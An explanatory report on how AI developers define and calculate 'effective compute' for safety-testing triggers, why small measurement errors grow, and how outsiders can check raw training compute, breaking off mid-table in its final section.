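# Why outside parties cannot check a developer's effective compute claims

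## What is effective compute, and who has promised to measure it?

Effective compute measures how good an AI model is by the amount of computation an older, fixed training method would have needed to produce a model that performs equally well. Researchers use it to track progress in AI because it combines growth in computing power with improvements in method. From 2023, some leading developers also used it in their safety policies, which said they would test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, once effective compute had risen by a set multiple. Anthropic and OpenAI have since removed those multiples, although the idea remains in one of Anthropic's risk thresholds.

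### Compute, loss and recipes

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, the network predicts each next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text, and training adjusts the numbers to improve its predictions. Later stages, with names such as fine-tuning and post-training, teach the model to follow instructions, use tools or refuse certain requests.

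Developers measure the arithmetic used to train a model in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations that the chips performed during the training run, so it is a physical quantity. The largest runs pass 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros.

Quality has to be measured separately, and the usual measure for pretraining is cross-entropy loss. The developer takes a held-out test set, which is text kept out of training, and records the probability the model gave to each actual next word. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, so lower is better. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a loss of about 2.3, and at one in five the loss is about 1.6. Perplexity expresses the same thing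 on another scale (10 and 5 in these examples). Loss is a convenient measure because it falls fairly smoothly as a developer trains larger models by the same method.

The loss also depends heavily on the recipe, which is everything that determines how much a training run gets out of its compute: the network's architecture, the data, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the network's numbers) and many settings. Recipes keep improving. Two developers, or one developer two years apart, can spend the same number of FLOP and end up with very different models.

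Effective compute puts those gains into the same unit as the compute itself. Suppose a new car makes a journey on 20 litres of petrol, and a car from ten years ago would have burned 60. Measured by the old car's consumption, the journey counts as 60 litres. Effective compute similarly measures a training run by how much compute older methods would have needed to get the same result, though usually nobody does the run with the older methods.

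Suppose a developer uses 2×10^25 FLOP to train a new model, and its reference recipe, the older one it measures against, would have needed 6×10^25 FLOP to match the result. The new model's effective compute is 6×10^25 FLOP, and its compute multiplier is three. The developer counts the 2×10^25 FLOP directly but normally estimates the 6×10^25 by extending a curve from smaller runs, since few companies would pay for a full-size model built the old way.

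The comparison goes back to work on algorithmic efficiency by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI in 2020. They measured how much less computation newer methods needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Effective compute instead measures how much more computation the old method would have needed to reach the new level.

### Anthropic's fourfold trigger

Serious tests for dangerous capabilities are slow, and training continues in the meantime. A developer therefore has to decide how far a model may advance between rounds of tests. Raw FLOP would be a poor guide. In the example above, if the last tested model had used 10^25 FLOP with the reference recipe, the new model would have twice its raw compute but six times its effective compute.

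In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of commitments on catastrophic risk, Anthropic (2023) used effective compute to decide when to test its models. It committed to test for the next level of dangerous capability after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. The tests were meant to give early warning, with a safety buffer that Anthropic aimed to set at sixfold. Because the buffer was wider than the fourfold interval, training could continue during testing. This buffer differs from the sixfold testing interval usually quoted for Google DeepMind's 2024 Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic thought it might have to test more dangerous generations of models at every doubling of effective compute.

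The 2023 definition described effective compute as "roughly" the compute it would have taken to train the model "if no improvements to pretraining or fine-tuning techniques are included". Anthropic said it would track this by measuring how capabilities scaled, and gave cross-entropy loss on a test set as an example. The definition was loose because it did not specify which older techniques counted as the starting point or which test set to use.

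In version 2.0, of October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold figure but lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. In a review of the first year that accompanied the change, and that remains on its public page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) reported that its latest evaluations had finished three days late. It also reported that the evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because its techniques could not yet predict such a buffer with confidence. It had relied instead on observation and rough predictions, which it judged to carry minimal risk. Anthropic had thus found one of the two multiples in the original scheme too hard to measure, and the new version dropped it.

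Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, gave the fullest definition. Its preliminary check classed a model as "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a comprehensive assessment if effective compute had risen by 4x or more, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Because the comparison was always with the last fully assessed model, small increases accumulated. For example, if one model had twice the effective compute of the assessed model, and the next had 2.5 times as much as that, the second would reach 5x and trigger a comprehensive assessment.

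In this version, a K-fold increase meant that a pretrained model improved on relevant tasks by as much as "scaling up the baseline model's training compute by a factor of K" would achieve. Anthropic planned to measure this on a weighted mix of datasets, such as coding and science, that were close to the dangers it worried about. It called the method an open research question and reserved the right to substitute a similar metric.

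Effective compute in version 2.2 is a different quantity from effective compute in the first version, from 2023. The example metric changed from loss on a test set to a weighted mix of chosen subjects, so whoever sets the weights influences the result. The 2023 version also included fine-tuning, but by 2025 Anthropic measured fine-tuning separately, by elapsed time, because it had no metric for its effect. A "4x" increase under the first version may therefore not represent the same amount of progress as a "4x" increase under version 2.2.

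Version 2.2 also used effective compute to decide whether a training run could go ahead. If a model needed the stricter safeguards that Anthropic calls the ASL-3 standard, and the company could not put them in place at once, it would not train another model of "comparable or greater capabilities" until the matching security measures were ready. Anthropic defined that phrase as 1x or more in effective compute.

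Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in force since July 2026, no longer contains any of these triggers. The company now publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model that it determines to be "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. The policy does not define this phrase by a numerical multiple. A second trigger applies to models in internal use if Anthropic determines that their risks significantly exceed those already analysed.

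The fourfold clause was most likely removed in version 3.0, the complete rewrite of February 2026, since the changelog entries for later versions describe other changes. The changelog gives no reason for the removal and refers readers elsewhere for the reasoning behind the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his own views, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic expected some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". Dropping a numerical trigger, which is a very hard commitment, fits that move. The 2025 footnote, with its open research question, suggests a second motive, that the number had never become reliable enough to serve as a trigger, but Anthropic has not given that as its reason in the policy.

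### OpenAI's twofold trigger

OpenAI's first full policy on catastrophic risk, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), set a tighter interval with less explanation. OpenAI promised to run its evaluations before, during and after training, as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability. That would include running them whenever effective compute rose by more than 2x or there was a "major algorithmic breakthrough".

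OpenAI did not define effective compute, and pairing it with a second condition, for breakthroughs in method, makes its meaning harder to guess. On the usual definition, such a breakthrough already raises effective compute, so the second condition would be largely redundant. The wording leaves open whether OpenAI meant that condition as a safeguard for advances that the measure would miss or register late, or used "effective compute" to mean something closer to raw compute.

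OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, replaced the clause's twofold trigger after sixteen months with a rule that covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release externally, agentic systems (those that carry out tasks on their own) that substantially extend the frontier of capability, and smaller updates with unexpectedly large gains. An internal Safety Advisory Group decides the doubtful cases. The list of twelve key changes at the back does not mention the twofold trigger. Elsewhere, OpenAI observes that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities without as much training as before. That would be a good reason to stop using a training-based measure, though OpenAI does not make that connection.

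For big public releases, the newer rule is easier for outsiders to follow because anyone can see that a model has come out. For internal models and small updates, the rule still depends on OpenAI's judgement of how much capability has grown. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

### What a claim looks like

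Anthropic published a clear example in June 2024, when the first version of its policy was in force. The new model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the last one to have gone through the full set of tests was Claude 3 Opus. In the *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, a short technical document issued with the release, Anthropic acknowledged that the new model was more capable than Opus. The company's entire claim about effective compute was part of one sentence, which stated that the new model "does not trigger the 4x effective compute threshold" for the full evaluation protocol.

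The addendum contains plenty of other measurements. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59.4% on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 50.4% for Opus, and 71.1% against 60.1% on a mathematics benchmark. On Anthropic's internal test of coding work in real software projects it solved 64% of the problems, where Opus had solved 38%. Human raters with legal expertise preferred its answers to those of Opus 82% of the time. For the statement about effective compute itself, a reader had this to go on:

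| Needed to check the claim | Given in the addendum |
|---|---|
| The earlier model in the comparison | Claude 3 Opus, by implication |
| The increase in effective compute | Only that it fell short of 4x |
| Raw training compute of either model | Nothing |
| The reference recipe | Nothing |
| The test set or tasks used for the comparison | Nothing |
| Either model's loss or score on that test | Nothing |
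| The scaling runs and the curve drawn from them | Nothing |
| The margin of error | Nothing |

Benchmark scores cannot show whether the model crossed the effective compute threshold, even though a jump from 38% to 64% on realistic coding looks large. Converting those 26 percentage points into a multiple of compute would require knowing how fast the score climbs when Anthropic trains larger models with its older recipe, and the addendum does not include that data. Training after pretraining can also raise a coding score considerably without changing the pretraining loss. Anthropic described the gains in risk-related areas as consistent with the "incremental training and elicitation techniques" it had applied, where elicitation means drawing out abilities that a model already has.

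The claim mattered little here, because Anthropic tested the model anyway. Its staff ran evaluations on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, on cybersecurity and on autonomous capabilities, and found that the model stayed below the company's thresholds of concern. The UK's AI Safety Institute tested a near-final version before release, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did an initial exploration of its autonomy. These tests are evidence of what the model could do, but checking the effective compute figure would require a separate inquiry into Anthropic's training records.

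### Who decides that testing must begin

Under these clauses the developer picked the reference recipe, chose the test, made the estimate and then used it to decide whether it had to run a comprehensive assessment. In version 2.2, Anthropic wrote that "no further testing is necessary" for a model below the "notably more capable" standard. A model at 3.8 times the effective compute of the last one assessed could skip the comprehensive assessment and a model at 4.1 times could not, although a different mix of test datasets might easily move an estimate by that much. Full testing takes time and can delay a release, so a company under commercial pressure has a reason to prefer the lower estimate. Nothing in the addendum suggests that Anthropic understated its figure in 2024, but a reader had no way to tell.

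Anthropic's policy had two backstops against a low estimate, both controlled by Anthropic. The calendar clause meant that a low estimate would normally delay a round of testing by some months rather than cancel it, and under version 2.2 the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could order a comprehensive assessment whatever the estimate was. Where the companies' policies provided for outside checks, those checks did not cover the compute measurement. OpenAI promised in 2023 that independent third parties would audit its evaluations and the corresponding safety measures, but it did not extend that promise to the measurement that would trigger an evaluation. The first version of Anthropic's policy mentioned external audits only in a tentative sketch of what a later, more dangerous level of model might require.

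Even without the multiples, an obligation in Anthropic's policy can still depend on the company's own estimate of how much its algorithmic efficiency has improved. Version 3.4 has a threshold for AI that automates research, and one way to reach it is for the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities to double, plausibly in large part because of that automation. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with "effective scaleup", which is essentially growth in effective compute. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the effective scaleup is ninefold, and a year at double speed would bring about 81-fold. Once Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed this threshold, it must put any heavily redacted Risk Report on that model through a full external review.

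## How does a developer calculate effective compute?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI explains in its policy how to calculate effective compute. Researchers elsewhere have published versions of the calculation, and these follow much the same steps. A developer chooses an older training recipe as a fixed reference, uses it to train a series of models with different amounts of compute, and fits a curve relating compute to the models' scores on a test. It then gives the new model the same test. Its effective compute is the amount of compute at which the curve reaches the new model's score.

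### Building the reference curve

To freeze a recipe, a developer has to fix both the network's design and the rules for what changes as models grow. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, count these rules as part of the training algorithm, along with everything else except compute. A larger network usually needs a different learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the network's numbers). The developer also has to divide a larger compute budget between a bigger network and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of it for the bigger network. Two years later the team behind DeepMind's Chinchilla model found that the two should grow in equal proportion. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), calculated that this change was equivalent to using 1.75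 times as much compute for models the size of GPT-2, and 4 times as much for models the size of Google's PaLM. A developer that froze the architecture but not this rule could therefore get very different answers depending on which rule it used.

If the old recipe is poorly tuned, the new one will also look better than it is. Gundlach and colleagues used as their reference an LSTM, the kind of network language models relied on before the transformer, today's standard design. They first tried the settings a 2017 paper recommended for dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random during training, and a small LSTM's loss fell only to 6.5. Without dropout, it fell to 5.9. Had they kept the recommended settings, they would have credited newer methods with a gain that the LSTM could get just by turning dropout off. When Davidson, Denain and colleagues had several baselines to choose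 from in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), they used the strongest, which gave a lower estimate of the gain. A company has little reason to tune a recipe it has abandoned, so poor tuning probably inflates effective compute more often than it lowers it.

The developer next does scaling runs. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a research update from a company that builds coding models, describes a way to do this with only a few runs. To evaluate each proposed change to its recipe, Magic trains three models spanning a hundredfold range of compute. It keeps the change if the fitted curve suggests a benefit at full size, because many changes that improved tiny models did nothing for big ones. However, a curve with a floor has three unknown numbers, so three final results would determine it exactly and leave no data to test the fit.

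Each run costs money, so a developer has to choose between a few large runs and many small ones. According to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, a large model is typically more informative than a small one, but training several small ones can be better because it reduces noise. Measurements from partway through each run also greatly improve the fit. A developer can generally estimate a model's final loss about a third of the way through training, and so can build a usable curve without finishing every run.

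Fitting the curve requires an estimate of the floor, the loss that no model could get below because text is partly unpredictable. Gundlach and colleagues put it at 1.9 for the web text they used, and the earlier estimates they list, for several collections of text, run from 1.68 to 2.01. The developer subtracts the floor from each measured loss. What remains usually follows a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in compute cuts it by the same percentage:

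R(C) = R0 × (C/C0)^(−a)

- C is an amount of training compute, and R(C) is the reference recipe's loss above the floor when it uses that amount.
- C0 is a chosen point on the curve, best placed within the range of the scaling runs, and R0 is the loss above the floor at that point.
- The exponent a describes how fast the loss falls. At a = 0.05, ten times the compute takes about 11% off the loss above the floor.

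### Placing the new model on the curve

The developer now scores the new model on the test set it used for the reference runs. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes how OpenAI scored 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on one fixed set of text from its own codebase. Pachocki (2026) published the results as perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. These are scores for finished models, and OpenAI would still need a reference curve for the same text to convert one into effective compute.

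Two recipes may also split text into different fragments. If the new recipe uses longer fragments, its models make fewer but harder predictions, so their average loss per fragment can rise even though they are no worse. Magic avoids this problem by dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes. It also removed from its tests any document that shared a 96-character passage with its training data, because a model trained on test material will score too well.

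The result depends heavily on the choice of test. Magic fitted a curve to its new recipe and calculated how much less compute the recipe would need to match DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The answer was 48 times less on private code, 45 times less on research papers and 127 times less on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Within the research papers, the multiplier was 120 for computer science and 21 for mathematics. Each figure may be a fair measurement, but anyone quoting one as the efficiency of Magic's recipe would have to name the test.

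Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that tests based on pretraining loss also miss the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as coding and learns from the results. That effect can be large. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was worth about ten times the pretraining compute. To include such gains, a developer can put benchmark scores on the curve in place of loss. Davidson, Denain and colleagues used a similar method for improvements made after training. They looked for a larger model that lacked the improvement and scored no higher than the smaller, improved model on the same benchmark. The ratio of the two models' training compute gave a lower bound on the gain.

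Once the new model has a score, the developer turns the formula round. If R is the new model's loss above the floor, then

effective compute = C0 × (R0/R)^(1/a)

and the compute multiplier is this figure divided by the new model's raw training compute. The developer has to count operations in the same way for both recipes. Magic, for example, multiplies the number of active parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model uses for each fragment of text) by the number of fragments in training, and then by six. This leaves out a minor part of the arithmetic, which does little harm as long as it is missing from both sides. The formula gives no answer at all if the new model's loss reaches the assumed floor, because then no amount of compute would get the old recipe there.

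### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer fits its reference curve and finds R0 = 0.50 at C0 = 10^24 FLOP, with a = 0.05. The last model to go through full testing had an effective compute of 10^25 FLOP, and the developer's policy requires a new round of tests at four times that. The developer trains a new model with 10^25 FLOP and measures a loss 0.42 above the floor.

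Dividing 0.50 by 0.42 gives 1.19. Since 1/a is 20, the developer raises 1.19 to the twentieth power, which gives about 33, and multiplies by 10^24. The effective compute is 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The compute multiplier is 3.3, and so is the increase since the last tested model, so no test is due. Small changes to the inputs change the outcome:

| Loss above the floor (R) | Exponent (a) | Effective compute | Increase since last tested model | Test due at 4x? |
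|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.05 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.3x | No |
| 0.415 | 0.05 | 4.2 × 10^25 | 4.2x | Yes |
| 0.42 | 0.06 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 1.8x | No |

### Why small errors grow

If a = 0.05 and the floor is 1.90, a drop in the loss above the floor from 0.42 to 0.415 lowers total loss by only about a fifth of one percent, from 2.320 to 2.315, but raises effective compute by 27%. The rise is this large because of the exponent 1/a. Extra compute reduces loss very little, so when the developer reads the curve backwards, a very small improvement in loss corresponds to a lot of compute. With the same a, a 1% error in the loss above the floor shifts effective compute by about 22%.

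Published curves are less extreme than this one. Gundlach and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the same 1% error would shift the answer by 11% or 16%. They also give a formula for models that follow the Chinchilla rule, in which compute equals 5.4 × 10^19 divided by (L − 1.69)^6.5, where L is the total loss. By this formula, a model needs about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP to reach a loss of 1.89 and about 2.6 × 10^24 to reach 1.88. Reducing the loss by 0.01 therefore still takes about 40% more compute.

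An error in the exponent distorts the result more the further the developer extends the curve. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that language-model recipes became 3,360 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, partly by extending curves from experiments of around 10^16 FLOP to training runs a million times larger. When they changed the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the curve fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. This error is much smaller if the developer's largest reference run comes within a factor of ten of the new model's effective compute, but the developer has to pay for that run.

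The fit's statistical margin of error reflects little of this. In the same study, the margins on the exponents were at most 0.001, and the researchers expected tuning, data and the choice of floor to cause more uncertainty than the fitting did. Other groups' exponents for transformers support this expectation. One replication that Gundlach and colleagues cite found values from 0.092 to 0.106, and the Chinchilla team, using different data and a different way of splitting text, found 0.154. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of papers on scaling curves, shows how much results depend on choices that researchers often don't report. Fifteen of the surveyed papers did not explain how they counted compute or parameters, although the counting method can change the result significantly.

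Errors in the floor and the exponent can partly cancel out. Suppose the developer in the example lowers its floor from 1.90 to 1.85 and refits the curve through the same reference losses at 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The exponent falls to about 0.046, and the new model's effective compute is 3.1 × 10^25, close to the original 3.3 × 10^25. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the choice of floor had relatively little effect on their exponents and totals.

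The error from the exponent also shrinks if the developer reads both models off the same curve. The last tested model's effective compute of 10^25 corresponds to a loss 0.446 above the floor. If the developer changes a from 0.05 to 0.06, that model's effective compute drops to 6.8 × 10^24, so the new model's 1.8 × 10^25 is an increase of 2.7x. The table shows 1.8x because it applies the changed curve only to the new model and leaves the old model at 10^25. A developer that revises its reference curve should recalculate its earlier models as well, or it will be comparing numbers from two different curves.

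### The size at which to compare

The developer also has to decide how large the models in the comparison should be. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, sets out two procedures with made-up numbers. He needed to separate better methods from bigger training runs because he was asking whether AI that improves its own software could set off very fast progress without additional hardware.

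In his example, a company trains its best 2025 model with 10^25 FLOP. In 2026 it trains a new model with a better recipe and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The natural procedure is to look up the finished 2026 model's performance on the curve for the 2025 recipe. If the old recipe would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match it, the gain is 10^26 / (3 × 10^25), or about 3x.

A developer could instead train a smaller model with the 2026 recipe, using only the 10^25 FLOP of the year before. If the old recipe would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match this smaller model, the gain is (2.5 × 10^25) / 10^25, or 2.5x. The two results differ because some improvements increase efficiency more in larger training runs. Davidson guesses that companies compare at the new model's size, and that rumours of tenfold efficiency gains each year come from that comparison.

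For a testing trigger, the comparison at the new model's size fits the definition better, since it rates the model that the company has built. In Davidson's example, it puts effective compute at ten times the 2025 level. A company that measured the gain at the smaller size and applied it to the full training run would get 2.5 × 3 × 10^25, or 7.5 times the 2025 level. Either figure would set off a 4x trigger, but in a year of slower progress the choice of procedure could determine whether the trigger is reached. The smaller comparison has practical advantages, because the company can make it before the full-size model exists and has to extend the 2025 curve only 2.5 times beyond the 2025 model, rather than ten times. Thomas Larsen, criticising the use of effective compute in safety policies, complained that people often quote it without giving the time, scale or benchmark, and Davidson's example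 supports his complaint about scale.

### Multiplying separate gains

A developer that never runs the old recipe at a large size can keep a running list of improvements, measure the gain from each in small experiments, and multiply the gains together. If one change is worth 1.5x and another 1.2x, the compute multiplier is 1.8, and the developer multiplies the raw compute of its next model by that number.

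Multiplying gains works well when each complete recipe replaces the one before it. Magic, for instance, charts gains of 1.9x, 11x and 24x over three generations of its recipe, for a total of 505x. These gains combine correctly if the company measures them all at the same level of performance, because the compute each intermediate recipe needs then cancels out.

Multiplying the gains from individual improvements is riskier because two improvements may solve the same problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that training runs with the old recipe often become unstable, and recovering from this wastes a third of the compute. A developer finds two different fixes, each of which cures the instability completely and gives a 1.5x gain when tested alone. Multiplying the gains gives 2.25x, but a recipe with both fixes is only 1.5 times as efficient as the old one.

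Gundlach and colleagues found a similar effect in small transformers. They tested changes to four parts of the modern recipe. The individual gains ranged from under 5% for the learning rate schedule to 87% for changing where the network rescales its internal signals. Multiplied together, the four estimates came to 3.55x, but when the researchers reverted all four parts at once, they measured a difference of 1.33x. They measured a gain of 7.9x for the whole path from the LSTM to the modern transformer, compared with 21.7x from multiplying the estimates.

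The researchers suggest an explanation by analogy with cars. A Model T engine might perform worse in an otherwise modern car than in a Model T, because the other parts no longer suit it. Swapping parts one at a time would then exaggerate each modern part's contribution. The size of the overcount is less certain than its direction. When the researchers used individual training curves instead of fitted ones, the joint gain from the four changes was 2.7x, still below 3.55x but twice the gain measured with the fitted curves.

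Such differences are large enough to affect a testing decision. A developer that doubled its raw compute and adopted all four changes would calculate a 7.1x rise in effective compute if it multiplied the separate gains. Using the joint measurements, it would calculate 2.7x or 5.4x, and only the second would exceed a 4x trigger for testing. Overcounting at least leads a developer to test too early. A developer can also undercount when an improvement depends on another part of the recipe. Adam, a widely used optimizer, makes transformers more efficient to train, but most of the best LSTMs used other optimizers. A developer that had tried Adam only on its old LSTM recipe could easily have left it off the list of improvements.

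## How can outsiders check raw training compute?

Raw training compute is the easiest part of an effective compute claim to check. It also matters on its own because the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 FLOP (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). Outsiders can estimate training compute from the size of the model and the amount of text it trained on, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. The two estimates draw on different records, so a developer that badly misstated one set would have to misstate the other to match.

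### Two ways to count

The parameter method, which Magic uses for its own models, needs two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

- N is the number of active parameters, those in use for each token (a word or word fragment).
- D is the number of tokens in the training run. If the model reads the same text twice, its tokens count twice.

The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per active parameter for each token. To predict a token, the network multiplies each active parameter by another number and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. Working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

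The hardware method ignores the model and looks at the machines:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization

Peak speed is the number of operations per second that a chip could do if it never had to wait. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100, which has a peak of 312 trillion operations per second. In a week at full speed, it would do 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Real chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Utilization is the fraction of the peak that they achieve. At 40% utilization, the same chip would do about 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP in a week.

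Utilization is the hardest of these inputs to guess from outside because it depends partly on the model's design. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, networks divided into sections, only a few of which process each token. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that average utilization in its experiments fell from 35.7% for models with one expert to 22.0% for models with 32. An outsider who assumed the higher figure for a 32-expert model would overstate its compute by about 60%. An estimator also has to know which number format the developer used, because the peak speed of most AI chips is about twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

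### Trying both on open models

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a paper on teaching models good behaviour from the start of training, reports enough figures to estimate training compute in two ways. Its larger model has 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens, which gives 9.0 × 10^21 FLOP at 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The run used 160 Nvidia GH200 chips for about 40 hours, or 6,300 chip-hours, at a sustained 415 trillion operations per second per chip. Multiplying chip time by speed gives 9.4 × 10^21 FLOP, within 5% of the first estimate. For the smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the two estimates are 1.0 × 10^21 and 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

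This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it looks. Training software usually calculates sustained speed from the model's dimensions and the time each step takes, so the 415 trillion figure probably already relies on a version of the parameter method. The chip-hours and peak speed don't depend on that method. At peak 16-bit speed, 6,300 hours on these chips would give 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP. The parameter estimate is 40% of that maximum, which is normal utilization for a well-run training job.

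The same check works on a model trained with hundreds of times more compute. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek reported pretraining a model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The active parameter and token counts give 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek also reported using 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 chip made for the Chinese market, which comes to about 2.66 million chip-hours.

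| | Synthetic Persona Pretraining, 3B model | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 3 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 500 billion | 14.8 trillion |
| Compute by the parameter method | 9.0 × 10^21 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Chip-hours | 6,300 | 2.66 million |
| Ceiling at full 16-bit speed | 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP | 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Implied utilization | 40% | 35% |

DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, so the ceiling for its run is higher than the figure in the table, by up to a factor of two, and the implied utilization could be as low as 17%. The utilization implied by either ceiling is believable for a mixture of experts. A large misstatement would be much less believable. If DeepSeek had secretly trained on three times as much text in the same chip-hours, its chips would have needed to run at 104% of their 16-bit peak, which is impossible, or 52%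 of their 8-bit peak, which would be remarkable for this kind of model. But outsiders would not notice a misstatement of 20%.

Heim and Koessler argue that the choice of measuring method is not critical, because the compute of the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. An error of 20% is small by comparison and would matter mainly to a developer whose model is just under a legal threshold.

### Confirming the total without seeing the recipe

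A developer could let an outsider confirm its total training compute without publishing anything about its models. Heim and Koessler count this among the main advantages of raw compute as a basis for regulation, because a cloud provider can monitor how much compute a customer uses without learning the model's architecture, training data or other trade secrets.

A compute provider can use the hardware method to estimate raw training compute without knowing the developer's training recipe. It already knows which chips it rents out, how many, and for how long, since it bills for them. It could narrow the range for utilization by measuring how much electricity the chips draw. None of this would reveal how the developer filtered the data or tuned the optimizer. The parameter method is more intrusive because it requires the number of active parameters and training tokens, which many companies keep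 secret.

However, an inspector can rarely isolate one training run from a provider's records alone. A developer may rent from several clouds and also own data centres. It may use the same chips to train a model one week, run experiments the next and then answer customers' questions. The inspector would also want the developer's job logs, which show what ran on which chips and when. They would check that the logged hours add up to the hours on the providers' bills, much as financial auditors compare a company's books with its bank statements.

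Outsiders can learn little about a single training run from a company's total spending. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024, using what they called an optimistic rental price, that a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $70 million. At that price, $10 billion would pay for about 140 such runs. Anthropic obviously didn't do that many in three months, so most of the money must have gone on other things, such as serving customers and running experiments.

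Rival governments would trust each other's records less than an auditor trusts a bank's. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, examines how states could check compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips. It describes six largely independent layers of verification. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower protections. The layers overlap so that a state that defeated one would still have to get past the others. Engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these devices, so the proposal is still mostly a research programme. Inspections of a cooperative company could begin with much simpler tools.

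### Anthropic's 10^26 disclosure

Outsiders without such access have to guess the inputs, and they can rarely check their guesses. In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. The same post included Anthropic's pretraining loss curve.

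Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of the models had used far less than 10^26 FLOP, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The report notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26 FLOP as their main compute threshold for frontier models, so some of the year's most capable models may have fallen below it. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP.

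IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. Anthropic has no access to its competitors' training data, so it is guessing about them, much as outsiders guess about Claude.

Some public estimates were not far off. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* put models like Claude Opus at around 10^26 FLOP, on the boundary that Anthropic later gave. Vladimir Nesov, who writes detailed compute estimates on LessWrong, had guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the initial training of the Opus 4 models. After the disclosure, he reviewed his assumptions in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. His reply is a useful public explanation of how such a guess can go wrong.

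Nesov had estimated model size partly from token prices. This method subtracts a plausible profit margin from the price of a token to estimate what it costs to produce, then estimates the model's size from that cost. The result depends on how efficiently the company's chips run when serving customers, and Nesov had assumed they run at 60% to 70% of their peak. If the true figure is nearer 40%, each token costs more to produce on a model of a given size, so a smaller model would account for the same prices. Nesov has revised his guess for Opus 4 from 650 billion active parameters to about 450 billion.

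He also halved his guess for the training text, from 120 tokens per active parameter to 60. The parameter method shows what the two changes do together:

| | Original guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
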